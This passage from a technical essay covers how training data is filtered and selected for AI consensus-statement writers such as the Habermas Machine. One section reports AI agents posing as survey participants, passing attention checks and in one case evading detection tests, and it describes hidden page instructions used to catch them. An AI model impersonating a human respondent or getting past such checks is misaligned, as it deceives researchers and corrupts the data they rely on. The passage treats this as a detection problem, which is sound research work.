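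If quality scores do follow agreement, they bring the majority's preferences back into a step that the researchers had deliberately kept free of them. Suppose people give a quality score of 6 to statements that support their own side and 3 to statements that support the other. In a group that splits four to one, a statement that supports the majority averages 5.4, and an equally well-written one that supports the dissenter averages 3.6. A filter that keeps statements above 5 will keep only the majority's, and the writing model will learn to write statements that favor the majority.

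A builder can check for this problem in the existing session data by comparing the quality scores that supporters and opponents of a position give the same statement. If opponents score it much lower, the builder could average each side's scores separately and weight the two averages equally. In the example, both statements would then score 4.5.

### Scores and rankings

Rankings only compare statements with each other, so they cannot show whether anyone accepts the winner. A group that hates all four of its candidates can still rank them. Scores rate each statement on its own and can show whether people accept it, but people use the scale differently and often give several statements the same score.

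Averaging the scores also assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large. The move from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" may matter far more to a group than the move from "agree" to "strongly agree", though both add one point. As a precaution, Bakker and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with each group's median instead of its mean, which didn't change the conclusions. They also used ordinal regression, a statistical method that accounts for the order of the labels without assuming equal distances between them.

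Tessler and colleagues asked for both rankings and endorsement scores, so that the scores could show how much support the winner of the rankings had. Collecting both takes little extra time because participants have already read everything.

Asking for both scores and a ranking also lets a builder check consistency without showing any statement twice. If someone scores statement A at 6 for agreement and statement B at 3 but ranks B higher, at least one answer is wrong. The check can't detect contradictions among statements with equal scores, and participants who remember their scores can copy them into the ranking. But repeat showings take up half of the 48 screens in Bakker and colleagues' sessions, and a builder who dropped them could use that time for more candidate statements.

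### The pull of longer statements

When Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators, they found that a statement's length affected its ranking, endorsement score and quality score. The machine's statements averaged 125.9 words and the humans' 105, even though the researchers had run several pilot tests to get the humans to write more. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a margin small enough that the difference in length could matter.

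To separate length from everything else, an analyst can include it in a regression. If P is the probability that a participant prefers statement A to statement B, a simple version is

ln [ P / (1 − P) ] = b₀ + b₁ × (length of A − length of B)

When the two statements are equally long, the last term disappears, and b₀ shows which writer people prefer. Tessler and colleagues report that the machine's advantage in endorsement remained after they controlled for length. They don't make the same claim in their article about the rankings or the quality scores in that experiment.

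A statement that covers five people's conditions needs more words than one that covers two, and participants may prefer it because it includes theirs. The regression removes this benefit along with any tendency to mistake length for thoroughness, so it may understate how good the longer statements are.

A small preference for length can compound over rounds of training. Suppose that in each round the quality filter chooses examples 10% longer than the average candidate, and the writing model learns to match them. After three rounds, its statements would be a third longer than at the start. Builders can track the average length from round to round. They can also show participants some candidates of similar length, so that participants have to judge those on something else.

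### Measuring consistency with kappa

Bakker and colleagues used linearly weighted Cohen's kappa to measure how well a participant's two sets of scores matched. The linear weights make a change of two points count twice as much as a change of one, whereas counting the share of unchanged scores would treat a change from 6 to 5 like a change from 6 to 1. Kappa also corrects for chance matches, which would otherwise inflate the agreement of people who use only one or two points of the scale.

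The formula is

κ = 1 − Σ |i − j| · o(i, j) / Σ |i − j| · e(i, j)

where both sums run over every pair of scores i and j. The term o(i, j) is the share of statements that the participant scored i the first time and j the second. The term e(i, j) is the share that would fall there by chance, which is the share of i among the first scores multiplied by the share of j among the second.

The numerator is the average change in a participant's scores between the two showings, and the denominator is what that average would be if the second set of scores were shuffled among the statements. A participant who repeats every score exactly gets a kappa of 1, and one who answers at random gets about 0. Bakker and colleagues kept participants whose kappa was roughly 0.6 or higher.

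Four invented participants show how this works for six statements:

| First showing | Second showing | Average change | Change by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 2, 7, 4, 3 | 6, 6, 2, 6, 4, 4 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 0.73 |
| 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6 | 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 6, 5, 2, 7, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 1, 6, 3, 2 | 1.00 | 2.11 | 0.53 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

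The participant with the scattered scores passes despite changing three of them by one point, while the one who likes everything fails after changing only two by one point. This is because shuffling scores that are all 5 or 6 also changes them very little, so small slips look like random answers. Someone who uses all seven points equally often can change their scores by 0.9 points on average and still pass, but the limit is only 0.2 for someone who alternates between 5 and 6.

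In the third row, the participant lowered every score by one point. They may have become stricter after seeing all the candidates, which is sensible because they had nothing to compare the first one with when they scored it. Their order of preference didn't change, and the reward model is trained only on comparisons between one person's scores, but filtering by kappa would still discard these comparisons.

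The last participant gave every statement a 6 both times. The formula then divides zero by zero, so whether the participant is kept depends on how the software handles an undefined result. A builder should decide in advance how to treat such participants, because they may be honestly content with every statement or may be clicking the same option to finish quickly.

Bakker and colleagues chose 0.6 for two reasons. In early batches of training data, the participants' kappas formed two clusters separated at about that value, which is also the conventional border between "moderate" and "substantial" agreement. The clusters are the better reason, since they suggest that there were two kinds of participant. The convention is more often used to compare two different raters, and a person should agree with themselves more closely than with someone else, particularly a few minutes later, when they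 may still remember their first answer. Bakker and colleagues call the cut-off relatively lenient.

### Whom the filter removes

The filter kept ratings from 1,028 of the 1,524 people who supplied training data (67%) and from 1,164 of the 1,687 in the evaluations (69%). It discarded the ratings of the other 1,019 participants.

Some of them presumably clicked at random. Others may have been easily pleased, like the participant in the second row of the table, or may have changed their minds when they reread the candidates. People who feel torn about a question might score the same compromise 3 and then 5. If they fail more often than people with firm views, the reward model learns mainly from those with firm views, although a consensus writer also has to satisfy undecided people.

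Bakker and colleagues report no comparison between the people they kept and the people they dropped, and nobody else seems to have tested whether the two groups' views differ. A builder can use the existing position statement ratings, which show which side each person took, to check whether the filter removes a larger share of one side than the other. If 75% of the majority passes but only 55% of the minority does, a minority that made up 30% of the participants will supply 24% of the remaining ratings. A builder could also train the reward model with and without the dropped ratings and see which version better predicts the choices of new participants.

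Discarding people who like everything affects the reward model less than one might expect, because its training data leaves out pairs of ratings that differ by one point or less. Someone who gives only 5s and 6s would contribute nothing to it anyway. Discarding them has a larger effect where the researchers average scores. If the filter removes many of these people, the average agreement in the evaluations will look lower than it was.

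The measure of unanimity could be wrong in the opposite direction, by overstating agreement. The filter removes one or two members from a group of five on average. If the researchers then counted only the remaining members, as the appendix implies but does not state, "unanimous" would mean that three or four people agreed. If each member independently has an 80% chance of accepting a statement, all five will accept it 33% of the time, but three remaining members will all accept it 51% of the time. Researchers who report unanimity should say how many people they counted.

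Kappa also doesn't measure whether a participant's scores are right. A participant could have a kappa of 1 while making the same mistake both times, such as misreading the scale and giving 1 for "strongly agree", always preferring the longest statement, or giving quality the same score as agreement.

A builder could catch reversed scales by comparing each person's rating of the position statement with what they wrote. A participant who rates "We should lower the speed limit" at 1 and then argues in writing for lowering it has probably misread the labels. For the reward model's data, the share of a participant's preferences that flip between the two showings would be a better test of reliability than kappa. The participant who became stricter would pass this test because none of their preferences flipped.

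Builders should fix the cut-off for any test of unreliable ratings before they see the results, since one chosen afterwards can be picked to make the model look better. Tessler and colleagues preregistered their exclusion criteria for all of their evaluation experiments. Bakker and colleagues set their cut-off from early training batches and used the same value for the evaluations.

### Respondents that aren't people

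Consistency checks are meant to catch bad data from tired or careless people. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, published in January 2026, points out that researchers designed their usual safeguards for inattention and misunderstanding, and that a language model can follow complex instructions reliably. A model told to defend an opinion and asked to score six statements twice would probably give nearly the same scores both times, which would make it one of the best raters in the dataset by the kappa test.

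The filter would even increase the machines' share. If 10% of recruits were machines that always passed, and 67% of the people passed, machines would make up 14% of the remaining raters. If 40% were machines, they would make up half.

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in a 2025 article in *PNAS* that such a respondent is possible by building an AI agent that answers surveys in the character of an invented person. According to the article's abstract, reproduced by the DC Sociological Society, the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also got past logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which are tasks that a machine can do and most people can't, so a correct answer gives the machine away. Westwood calls the threat to online surveys potentially existential.

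Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, think Westwood overstates the problem. They distinguish a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer, a person who hands an agent the link to one survey, and an agent that runs its own account on a survey platform with no human involved. They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey once it has the link. To earn money at scale, it would also have to build a believable account history and get past the platform's checks on devices and behaviour. They also complain that nobody can reproduce his result because he withheld his code. *PNAS* rejected their reply. One of its five authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, which is a reason for caution, though their distinction is useful.

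In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on a range of AI agents. Many of the tests were useless because they caught hardly any agents or also flagged more than 16% of the real people. Five worked well, and the researchers used them on seven platforms, counting anyone who failed at least one as a possible AI agent.

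The table gives their results, with a column added for what each rate would mean for randomly formed groups of five.

| Source of participants | Failed at least one test | Groups of five with at least one such member |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% | 11% |
| Prolific | 6.0% | 27% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 36% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 44% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 47% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 54% |
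| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 66% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 93% |

The platform samples were small, between 76 and 205 people. A failed test also doesn't prove that a machine was answering, because some people who failed may have looked up an answer or pasted in text. Prolific's failure rate was not clearly different from that of people the researchers watched take the survey. But the differences between platforms are large, and a builder who chooses a platform by price alone could end up with suspect members in most groups.

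A machine posing as a participant does more damage in a group deliberation than in an ordinary survey, where the analyst can delete its row. In a consensus session, its opinion has already gone into the writing model's prompt, and the real members have rated statements written to accommodate it. Deleting the machine's ratings afterwards does not remove its influence on everyone else's data. A builder should run the detection tests before forming groups, for example during the comprehension test.

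The opinions may also differ from those of real people. Zhang and colleagues asked their respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, while those who passed gave an average of 1.04. The average on Mechanical Turk was well above the average among people surveyed in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the suspect responses. A model trained on such data could learn to find common ground between people and a position that hardly any of them hold.

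The tests detected all six agents that outside experts built without knowing what the tests were. A seventh agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey, was never detected. But it took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finished in about eight, and it cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody would currently make money this way. Consensus sessions last longer and pay more, so an agent might be profitable there, although a slow one would have trouble meeting a five-minute limit for each opinion.

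### Opinions that a chatbot helped to write

A real person using a chatbot is harder to detect than an autonomous agent, and probably more common. Bakker and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Tessler and colleagues collected theirs in 2023, when some participants could have been using it.

In a pilot study reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Copying a question doesn't prove that someone sent it to a chatbot, but many of the answers read as if a model had written them. One included the sentence "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Rilla and colleagues also cite an experiment in which up to 24% of crowdworkers used a language model after the researchers had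 asked them not to.

This is compatible with the 6% that Zhang and colleagues found on the same platform. Their tests are designed to detect agents that complete a whole survey, and the researchers acknowledge that the tests may miss people who only use a model to improve their answers.

Chatbot help does the most harm to consensus data when participants use it to write their opinions. Rilla and colleagues warn that model-written answers vary less than people's own and lean towards the views that dominate the training data. Someone who wants lower speed limits might ask a chatbot for a paragraph and get one that weighs safety against convenience and recommends a balanced approach. Opinions like this would leave little disagreement for the writing model to resolve. The reward model would be trained on a moderate opinion paired with ratings from someone who isn't moderate.

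People can also be false participants without using AI. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes respondents who looked like bots but were people in other countries, often with little English, who filled in surveys for the money. They would struggle to write a paragraph on British politics without help, so they now have a strong reason to use a chatbot.

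Bakker and colleagues' main defence was to disable pasting. Rilla and colleagues report that such restrictions somewhat reduce language model use, as do explicit requests not to use one. But disabling pasting also removes a useful clue. Zhang and colleagues' most effective test analysed typing patterns, and it worked partly because the software could recognise pasted text. A builder could allow pasting in a practice question, record who does it, and block it in the real session.

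Researchers can also put a hidden instruction on the page that people can't see but a machine reads, telling it to give some unlikely answer. Zhang and colleagues found two versions of this effective. In a consensus session, the instruction belongs in the screening questions, not on the opinion page, because an odd phrase in an opinion could end up in the group's statement. Screen readers may read the hidden text aloud to some blind participants, so researchers should ask a follow-up question before excluding anyone who fails.

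Designers can more easily build agents that evade tests they know about, so Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests and keep developing new ones. The most secure option that Rilla and colleagues describe is to have participants answer aloud in a supervised video call. This takes far more staff time and raises privacy concerns, which are serious when people are talking about immigration or Brexit. Someone building a dataset might supervise only a few groups and compare their opinions with those of the unsupervised groups. If the unsupervised opinions were noticeably smoother and more alike, the builder would have reason to distrust the rest of the data, even if the ratings were consistent.

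## Selecting the examples and fine-tuning on them

After removing unreliable raters, a builder has a handful of quality scores for each statement and has to decide which statements the writing model should imitate. Bakker and colleagues used a short rule based on average quality. It is easy to reproduce, though the paper and its appendix give different values for one of the numbers. The rule leaves out agreement, and nobody seems to have tested that choice against the alternatives.

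### The selection rule

The appendix describes the procedure in enough detail to write it as an algorithm.

1. Put 80% of the training questions in a training set and the other 20% in a validation set, along with all their statements.
2. For each statement, average the quality ratings of the participants who passed the kappa check.
3. In the training set, keep statements that average above 5 ("somewhat good quality"). In the validation set, keep only those above 6 ("good quality").
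4. Clean each statement. Cut everything after the first line break, delete text repeated from the prompt, such as the label "Opinion:", and strip quotation marks and spaces from both ends.
5. Put the question and the opinions into the zero-shot prompt, with the statement as the target. Shuffle the opinions again at the start of every epoch, meaning every full pass through the training set.

Suppose four reliable participants give a statement quality ratings of 6, 5, 6 and 3. The average is exactly 5.0, so the statement fails. If the group's fifth member gave it a 7 but failed the consistency check, counting that rating would raise the average to 5.4 and put the statement into the training set.

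One participant's rating can also decide whether a statement passes. In this example, if the participant who gave a 3 had given a 4, the average would have been 5.25 and the statement would have passed. A typical group of five has only three or four reliable raters, so many borderline statements pass or fail by chance.

Splitting by question keeps the six statements written for one group from being divided between the training and validation sets. Near-repeats, such as the two questions on banning cigarettes and tobacco, can still end up in different sets, so validation may have slightly overstated the model's performance.

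The cleaning step cuts everything after the first line break, so every target is a single paragraph and the model learns to stop after one. A builder who wants longer statements with separate points would have to change this step.

The filter is fairly lenient. The 1,524 people in the training sessions would have formed between 305 and 381 groups of four or five. If each group rated six statements on each of four questions, there were roughly 7,300 to 9,100 statements, four-fifths of them on training questions. The final training set had 3,880 examples, so about half to two-thirds of the statements on training questions passed the filter.

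### Whether the threshold was 5 or 6

Bakker and colleagues say in the main text of their paper that they fine-tuned on statements with a mean quality of 6 or higher. Their appendix gives the threshold as above 5 for training and above 6 only for validation. The appendix is probably right, since it also describes how they arrived at 5, and they may have given the validation figure in the main text by mistake.

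The researchers tried thresholds of 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 for the training set. A higher threshold gives better examples but fewer of them, and 5 gave the best results on the validation set. Someone who followed the main text would therefore train on a smaller set that gave worse results in this comparison.

"Best" here means the lowest perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens it is

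perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | question, opinions, earlier tokens) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Fine-tuning lowers the same quantity on the training examples.

Perplexity can be measured without new participants, but it is an indirect test. The validation texts came from the prompted model and, in the second round, from the first fine-tuned model. A new model scores well if it assigns those texts high probability, whether or not people would like the statements it writes. A model that had learned to write better statements in a different style might even have worse perplexity. The researchers also trained each model with a single random seed, so small differences between neighbouring thresholds could be due to chance.

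The best threshold also depends on how much data there is. A builder with 1,525 examples needs to keep most of them, but with ten times as many statements, a threshold of 5.5 or 6 might do better. Anyone with a larger dataset should therefore repeat the comparison and, if possible, have people rate statements from the two best models.

### Filtering on quality or on agreement

Bakker and colleagues used fine-tuning only to familiarise the model with the prompt and improve its writing. They left agreement out of the filtering criteria so that the reward model would have different stances to select from.

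To see what the alternatives would teach the model, suppose four members of a group want to keep the speed limits and one wants to lower them. All five rate four statements as follows.

| Statement | Average quality | Average agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the limits | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2 |
| Lower the limits | 5.4 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Keep most limits but lower them near schools | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5 |
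| Everyone wants safer roads | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5 |

The quality filter keeps the first three. Two of them take a side, so the model learns to write good arguments for either side, and the reward model is used to select among them. This works if the reward model is accurate and the 16 candidates include the compromise. If the fine-tuned model mostly writes one-sided statements, the group gets a statement for the better-liked side.

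A filter that kept statements with average agreement above 5 would drop "Lower the limits" and keep the platitude about safer roads. After fine-tuning on thousands of examples chosen this way, the model would learn to write statements that side with the majority or say very little, and the reward model would have few other stances to rank.

Filtering on the least satisfied member's rating best fits the purpose of the system. If every member has to give at least a 5, only the compromise and the platitude remain. Adding the quality threshold removes the platitude and leaves the compromise, the only statement in the table that a consensus writer should imitate.

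Both agreement filters favor questions that nobody disagrees about, because almost any sensible statement on them scores high on agreement. The table doesn't show this problem because it covers only one group. About half to two-thirds of the rounds in the 2022 evaluations were undivisive, so a fixed agreement threshold would fill the training set with easy cases. A builder could avoid this by comparing statements within each group and keeping, say, the two that its least satisfied member liked best.

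A filter on the least satisfied member would also shrink the data. In the evaluation, the fine-tuned model without reranking wrote two statements per question, and at least one of them won over the whole group in 31.9% of divisive rounds. Between 16% and 32% of its statements on divisive questions therefore did so, depending on how often both succeeded. The lowest score also depends on whose ratings are missing. A statement with two reliable raters passes the filter more easily than one with five, and the person whose ratings the researchers dropped may have been the dissenter.

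There is some evidence that selecting examples for quality alone doesn't teach a model to bridge divisions. Participants agreed more strongly with the fine-tuned model's statements, even without reranking, than with the few-shot model's. But on divisive questions, the fine-tuned model won the whole group's agreement no more often than the prompted models did.

| Model | Divisive rounds with a statement that everyone accepted |
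|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 33.8% |
| Few-shot | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned, no reranking | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuned, with reranking | 40.8% |

The margins of error are about five percentage points either way, so fine-tuning may have helped slightly. The fine-tuned model looked slightly better on a weaker measure, with 58.8% of its statements dividing the group less than the position statement had, compared with 53.1% for the few-shot model and 54.6% for the zero-shot model. Even so, people who already lean towards the statement like it more while the dissenter still disagrees, as one would expect from training on well-written texts that often take a side.

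Many of the final training examples were also selected for predicted agreement, not just for quality. In the second round, the reward model picked six statements out of 48 by predicted agreement before anyone rated their quality. Statements picked this way supplied 2,355 of the final 3,880 examples, or 61%. This may help explain why the final model's average agreement rose, and it makes the 2022 results weaker evidence for filtering on quality alone.

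A direct comparison would fine-tune the same model on different selections from the same ratings, then ask new groups to judge the results. The closest experiment selects among statements as they are generated and doesn't retrain the model. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to write statements from questions and opinions in the Habermas Machine dataset. The paper scores each statement by its perplexity for every participant and counts only the worst score, which represents the least satisfied participant. One method generates four statements and keeps the one whose worst score is best.

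This is a sensible way to search for compromises, but it can't show which training filter to use. The method uses the same formula to choose statements and to score them, which gives it an advantage over the Habermas Machine, which chose statements by predicted rankings. No participant rated the results, and a model can assign a high probability to a statement, given someone's opinion, that the person wouldn't accept.

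The published Habermas Machine data would allow a proper test of different selection rules. A builder could draw three training sets from it, selecting one by quality, one by average agreement, and one by quality combined with the least satisfied member's agreement. The sets should be the same size, because otherwise the model trained on the largest set might perform best only because it had more examples.

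Until someone runs that test, a mixture seems safest. A builder could keep the quality threshold, which preserves the variety that reranking needs, and repeat examples from divided groups when every reliable rater accepted them. The training data would then contain more compromises without losing the other stances.

### Why the model learns from its own statements

Many systems learn a writing task from human demonstrations, but Bakker and colleagues found they didn't need any because the prompted model already wrote many statements good enough to train on. They also worried that a model would copy weak demonstrations along with good ones. That is a fair objection to training on every human-written statement, but participants could rate those statements too, and the same threshold would remove the weak ones.

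The practical objections to using human writers are stronger, because a writer has to read the opinions and draft a statement while the group waits. Tessler and colleagues report that their human mediators needed several minutes, whereas the Habermas Machine took seconds. A group that rates six statements per question would need six writers or have to wait a very long time.

Their experiment also gives some idea of how good such demonstrations would be. They formed 75 groups of six, randomly picked one member of each as the mediator, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a bonus of up to about half of the base pay. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%, so the better human statements would clearly have been usable as training examples.

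These mediators were compared with the finished system. In the first round of data collection, they would have been compared with a prompted Chinchilla that sometimes answered with just "No" and a sentence. Human demonstrations would probably have been most valuable then, and a few hundred might have replaced part of that round. The gain is likely to be much smaller for a builder who starts with a current model.

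Another advantage of training on the model's own statements is that the model already assigns them fairly high probability, so fine-tuning only has to make it write that way more often. This may be why 1,525 examples were enough to change a model with 70 billion parameters. Training on human statements would also require the model to learn an unfamiliar style, but those statements could contain kinds of compromise that the model never writes, and that filtering its output therefore can't supply.

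*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) suggests a way to combine the two. In Community Notes, users of the social network X write short notes that add context to posts, and other users rate them. The paper proposes training note-writing models on those ratings, rewarding new styles and framings as well as high predicted scores, and having the models learn from notes that people wrote. For consensus writing, the equivalent would be a bonus for statements unlike those already in the training set. This is only a proposal, and the bonus could also reward statements that are merely odd.

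Bakker and colleagues compare their approach to expert iteration. In the original method, a neural network proposes moves in a board game, a search algorithm looks ahead to find better ones, and the network then trains on those moves. In the consensus loop, human ratings replace the search, with help from the reward model in the second round.

The comparison is useful but limited. A search can find a winning line that the network would almost never have played, and the rules of the game confirm that it wins. Raters only see what the model wrote, and their scores are opinions. The loop stops improving the model once participants can no longer tell the better statements from the others, even if better ones are possible.

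### The training runs

Each training step adjusts the model's parameters using one batch of examples. The figures below for the two rounds are for a batch size of 256.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | 1,525 | 2,355 |
| Examples used for training | 1,525 | 3,880 |
| Steps | 85 | 145 |
| Epochs | 14.3 | 9.6 |

The first round of training ran for 85 steps of 256 examples, or 21,760 examples in total, which works out to 14.3 epochs. The researchers ended each run when perplexity on the validation set stopped falling, because that is when the model starts to memorise its examples.

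Both fine-tuning runs started from the original pretrained Chinchilla, so the first fine-tuned model influenced the second only through its statements in the training data. The second run also used the first-round examples, although the later ones were presumably better.

Bakker and colleagues train for 14 epochs, which is more than most fine-tuning uses. They explain that the model rarely sees exactly the same example twice because they shuffle the opinions every time. This is true for statements written from five opinions, which can appear in 120 orders, but three opinions have only six orders, so most of the 14 passes repeat one the model has already seen. The target text also stays the same in every epoch. Shuffling teaches the model to ignore the order of the opinions, but it provides less new material than the explanation suggests.

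They used the AdamW optimiser, a standard method for adjusting the parameters, with a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and theirs was lower than in most earlier work. They tried higher and lower values, but this one gave the lowest perplexity. They trained every layer of the model except the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers.

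To save memory, the researchers stored the parameters in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. With such a low learning rate, ordinary rounding would erase many of the adjustments, since adding a tiny amount to a rounded number often gives the same number back. They therefore used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with a higher probability for the closer value, so that small adjustments are preserved on average. The 70 billion parameters still needed 64 Google TPU v3 cores.

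The wording of the prompt mattered even after fine-tuning. The model learned more reliably, and from fewer examples, when the researchers kept the sentence about a citizens' jury than when they left it out. The sentence presumably starts the model off closer to the kind of text it has to learn.

Bakker and colleagues stopped after two rounds because data and training were expensive and the second round had improved the models relatively little. The Habermas Machine's writing model went through three iterations on roughly 5,000 examples each, also with a quality threshold of 5, and each iteration included top statements from earlier ones. The examples covered two tasks, drafting a statement and revising it in response to critiques. If they were evenly divided, each task had about 2,500, fewer than the 3,880 that Bakker and colleagues used for drafting alone.

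### Whether the statements become more alike

A model that trains on a selection of its own statements will write more of whatever the raters prefer. If this continues long enough, the model may write little else, and the candidates for reranking will then cover few stances.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens in a simplified version of this loop. In each round, the model produces several outputs, a person picks one, and a new model trains only on the picks. The chance of picking output x grows with its reward r(x), a number for how much people like it. With many outputs to choose from, the probability of x changes from one round to the next by the rule

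p(x, next round) = p(x) × e^(r(x)) / average of e^r

Outputs with an above-average e^r become more common and the rest become rarer. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average e^r rises until only the best-liked outputs remain. The rise in each round is at least proportional to the variance of e^r, so the loop relies on variety among the outputs and reduces it as the model improves. After t rounds, the result matches RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the original model, so each extra round lets the model move further from the original.

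A quality threshold has a similar effect. Suppose the model writes two kinds of statement equally often, and 80% of one kind pass the filter but only 40% of the other. The first kind then makes up 67% of the training examples after one round, 80% after two and 89% after three. If the second kind takes the dissenter's side, and perhaps passes less often because the majority gives it lower quality ratings, the reward model will soon have few such statements to choose from.

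The consensus studies differ from this model in ways that should slow the narrowing. They ran only two or three rounds, and each round had new questions and opinions that needed different statements. Selecting by threshold also narrows more slowly than picking a single winner, because a threshold stops favouring one kind of statement over another once nearly all of both kinds pass.

Keeping older examples also helps. Ferbach and colleagues show that if every round includes data from a fixed source, such as the original model, the average reward still rises but the model stays within a limited distance of that source. In the second round of the 2022 study, 39% of the examples came from the prompted model. However, they had all passed the same quality filter, so they are a less neutral reference than the theory assumes.

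After two rounds, the 2022 model's candidates were still varied enough for reranking to help, as the rise from 31.9% to 40.8% on divisive questions shows. But the drop in clearly different rating pairs between the two rounds could mean that the candidates were becoming more alike.

Changing who selects the examples might preserve variety for longer. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop that switches at random between two groups of raters' preferences, using the first group's with probability q. Under certain conditions, the model keeps producing outputs that each group favours. If neither group much likes the other's favourites, the share of outputs favoured by the first group settles close to q.

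The guarantee is weaker when the minority also likes the majority's statements. Falahati and colleagues measure this overlap with a leakage factor between 0 and 1, which limits how strongly one group's choices can boost the other group's favourites. The first kind's share is certain to stay below 100% only if q is less than 1 minus the second group's leakage. For example, if the majority does 80% of the selecting (q = 0.8) and the minority's leakage is 0.1, the majority's kind of statement can't rise above 80/90, or about 89%. If the minority's leakage is 0.25, that limit disappears and its kind of statement could die out.

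These proofs concern idealised models and are illustrated with experiments on artificial data and natural images, so they don't show how quickly a language model's outputs would narrow. They do suggest that averaging everyone's scores gives the loop a single target, whereas alternating between the two sides preserves two. Preserving both is only partly welcome for consensus writing, because the model could end up writing excellent statements for each side but few compromises. A builder could select some examples by the majority's ratings, others by the dissenters' ratings, and the rest by the least satisfied member's score.

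Raters' preferences can also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) points out that earlier work treats preferences as fixed, and models a loop in which they drift towards what the latest model writes. Bakker and colleagues limited this drift by recruiting new participants for every session. But people now read a lot of text by language models outside the study, and may come to expect good statements to have the same balanced tone. Quality ratings would then favour that tone from the first round.

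A builder can measure narrowing with little effort after each round. The new model writes 16 candidates for each of a fixed set of questions and opinions, and the builder places them on the line between "yes" and "no" that Tessler and colleagues used to measure minority weight. If the candidates for divided groups move closer together from one round to the next, the builder can add earlier examples with the missing stances before training again.

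## What models learn from the selected statements

Selecting good examples is useful only if the trained model then writes statements that new groups prefer. Bakker and colleagues and Tessler and colleagues each tested this and found that people preferred the trained system's statements to the alternatives. It is harder to tell which part of the training caused this, and developers who start from a current model may not need every part.

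### The trained system against prompted models

Bakker and colleagues compared four methods, all using the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Two used only prompting, one with worked examples and one without. In the third, a fine-tuned model wrote a single statement. In the full system, the fine-tuned model wrote 16 statements, and the software kept the one with the highest predicted average agreement.

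The test on familiar topics involved 530 people in groups of five, and the test on new topics involved 267 people in groups of four. For each question, participants rated eight statements, two from each method.

To compare two methods, the researchers averaged each group's agreement ratings for each method's statements and counted how often each had the higher average, leaving out ties. The full system beat both prompted models in more than 70% of these comparisons. In a separate experiment with 224 people, it won 79.9% of the time against the few-shot prompt and 82.0% against the zero-shot one. It also won when the researchers compared each group's lowest rating instead of its average, so the least satisfied members were better off too.

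A win rate shows how often one method did better, but not by how much. Counting groups instead of individuals also makes a small advantage look larger. If each of five members independently had a 60% chance of preferring one method's statement, most of the group would prefer it 68% of the time.

The absolute results are more modest. On divisive questions, 65.6% of the full system's statements divided the group less than the position statement had. In 40.8% of rounds on these questions, at least one of the system's two statements got "somewhat agree" or better from everyone.

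### What fine-tuning and reranking each added

To separate the steps, Bakker and colleagues fitted an ordinal regression to the individual agreement ratings. It allowed for generous and strict participants, for easy and hard questions, and for the possibility that a method suits some people or questions better than others. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds that a rating falls above a given point k on the scale, and it is the same for every k:

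coefficient = change in ln [ P(rating above k) / P(rating k or below) ]

| Step added | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning instead of few-shot prompting | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Reranking 16 statements instead of writing one | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The paper reports no reliable benefit from worked examples on either set, although its figures for new topics are inconsistent. A coefficient of 0.17 with the reported standard error of 0.089 gives a z score of 1.9, close to the usual threshold for significance, but the paper gives 1.4.

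If half the ratings of few-shot statements were "agree" or higher, fine-tuning would raise that share to 60% on familiar topics and 59% on new ones. Adding reranking would raise it to 63% and 65%, respectively. Fine-tuning accounts for about 77% of the combined gain on familiar topics and 57% on new ones. Reranking may help more where the writing model has had less relevant practice, but the difference between its effects on familiar topics (0.12) and new ones (0.26) is small enough to be due to chance.

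On divisive questions, fine-tuning loses this lead, because the rise to 40.8% in unanimous support came only with reranking.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A supporter who moves from "somewhat agree" to "agree" raises the coefficient but doesn't affect whether the group is unanimous. A divided group can become unanimous only if someone who was neutral or opposed starts agreeing. Fine-tuning seems to have taught Chinchilla to argue for a position in a way that people who already supported it liked better, while reranking helped find a position that more of the group could accept.

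### Whether the statements fit the group

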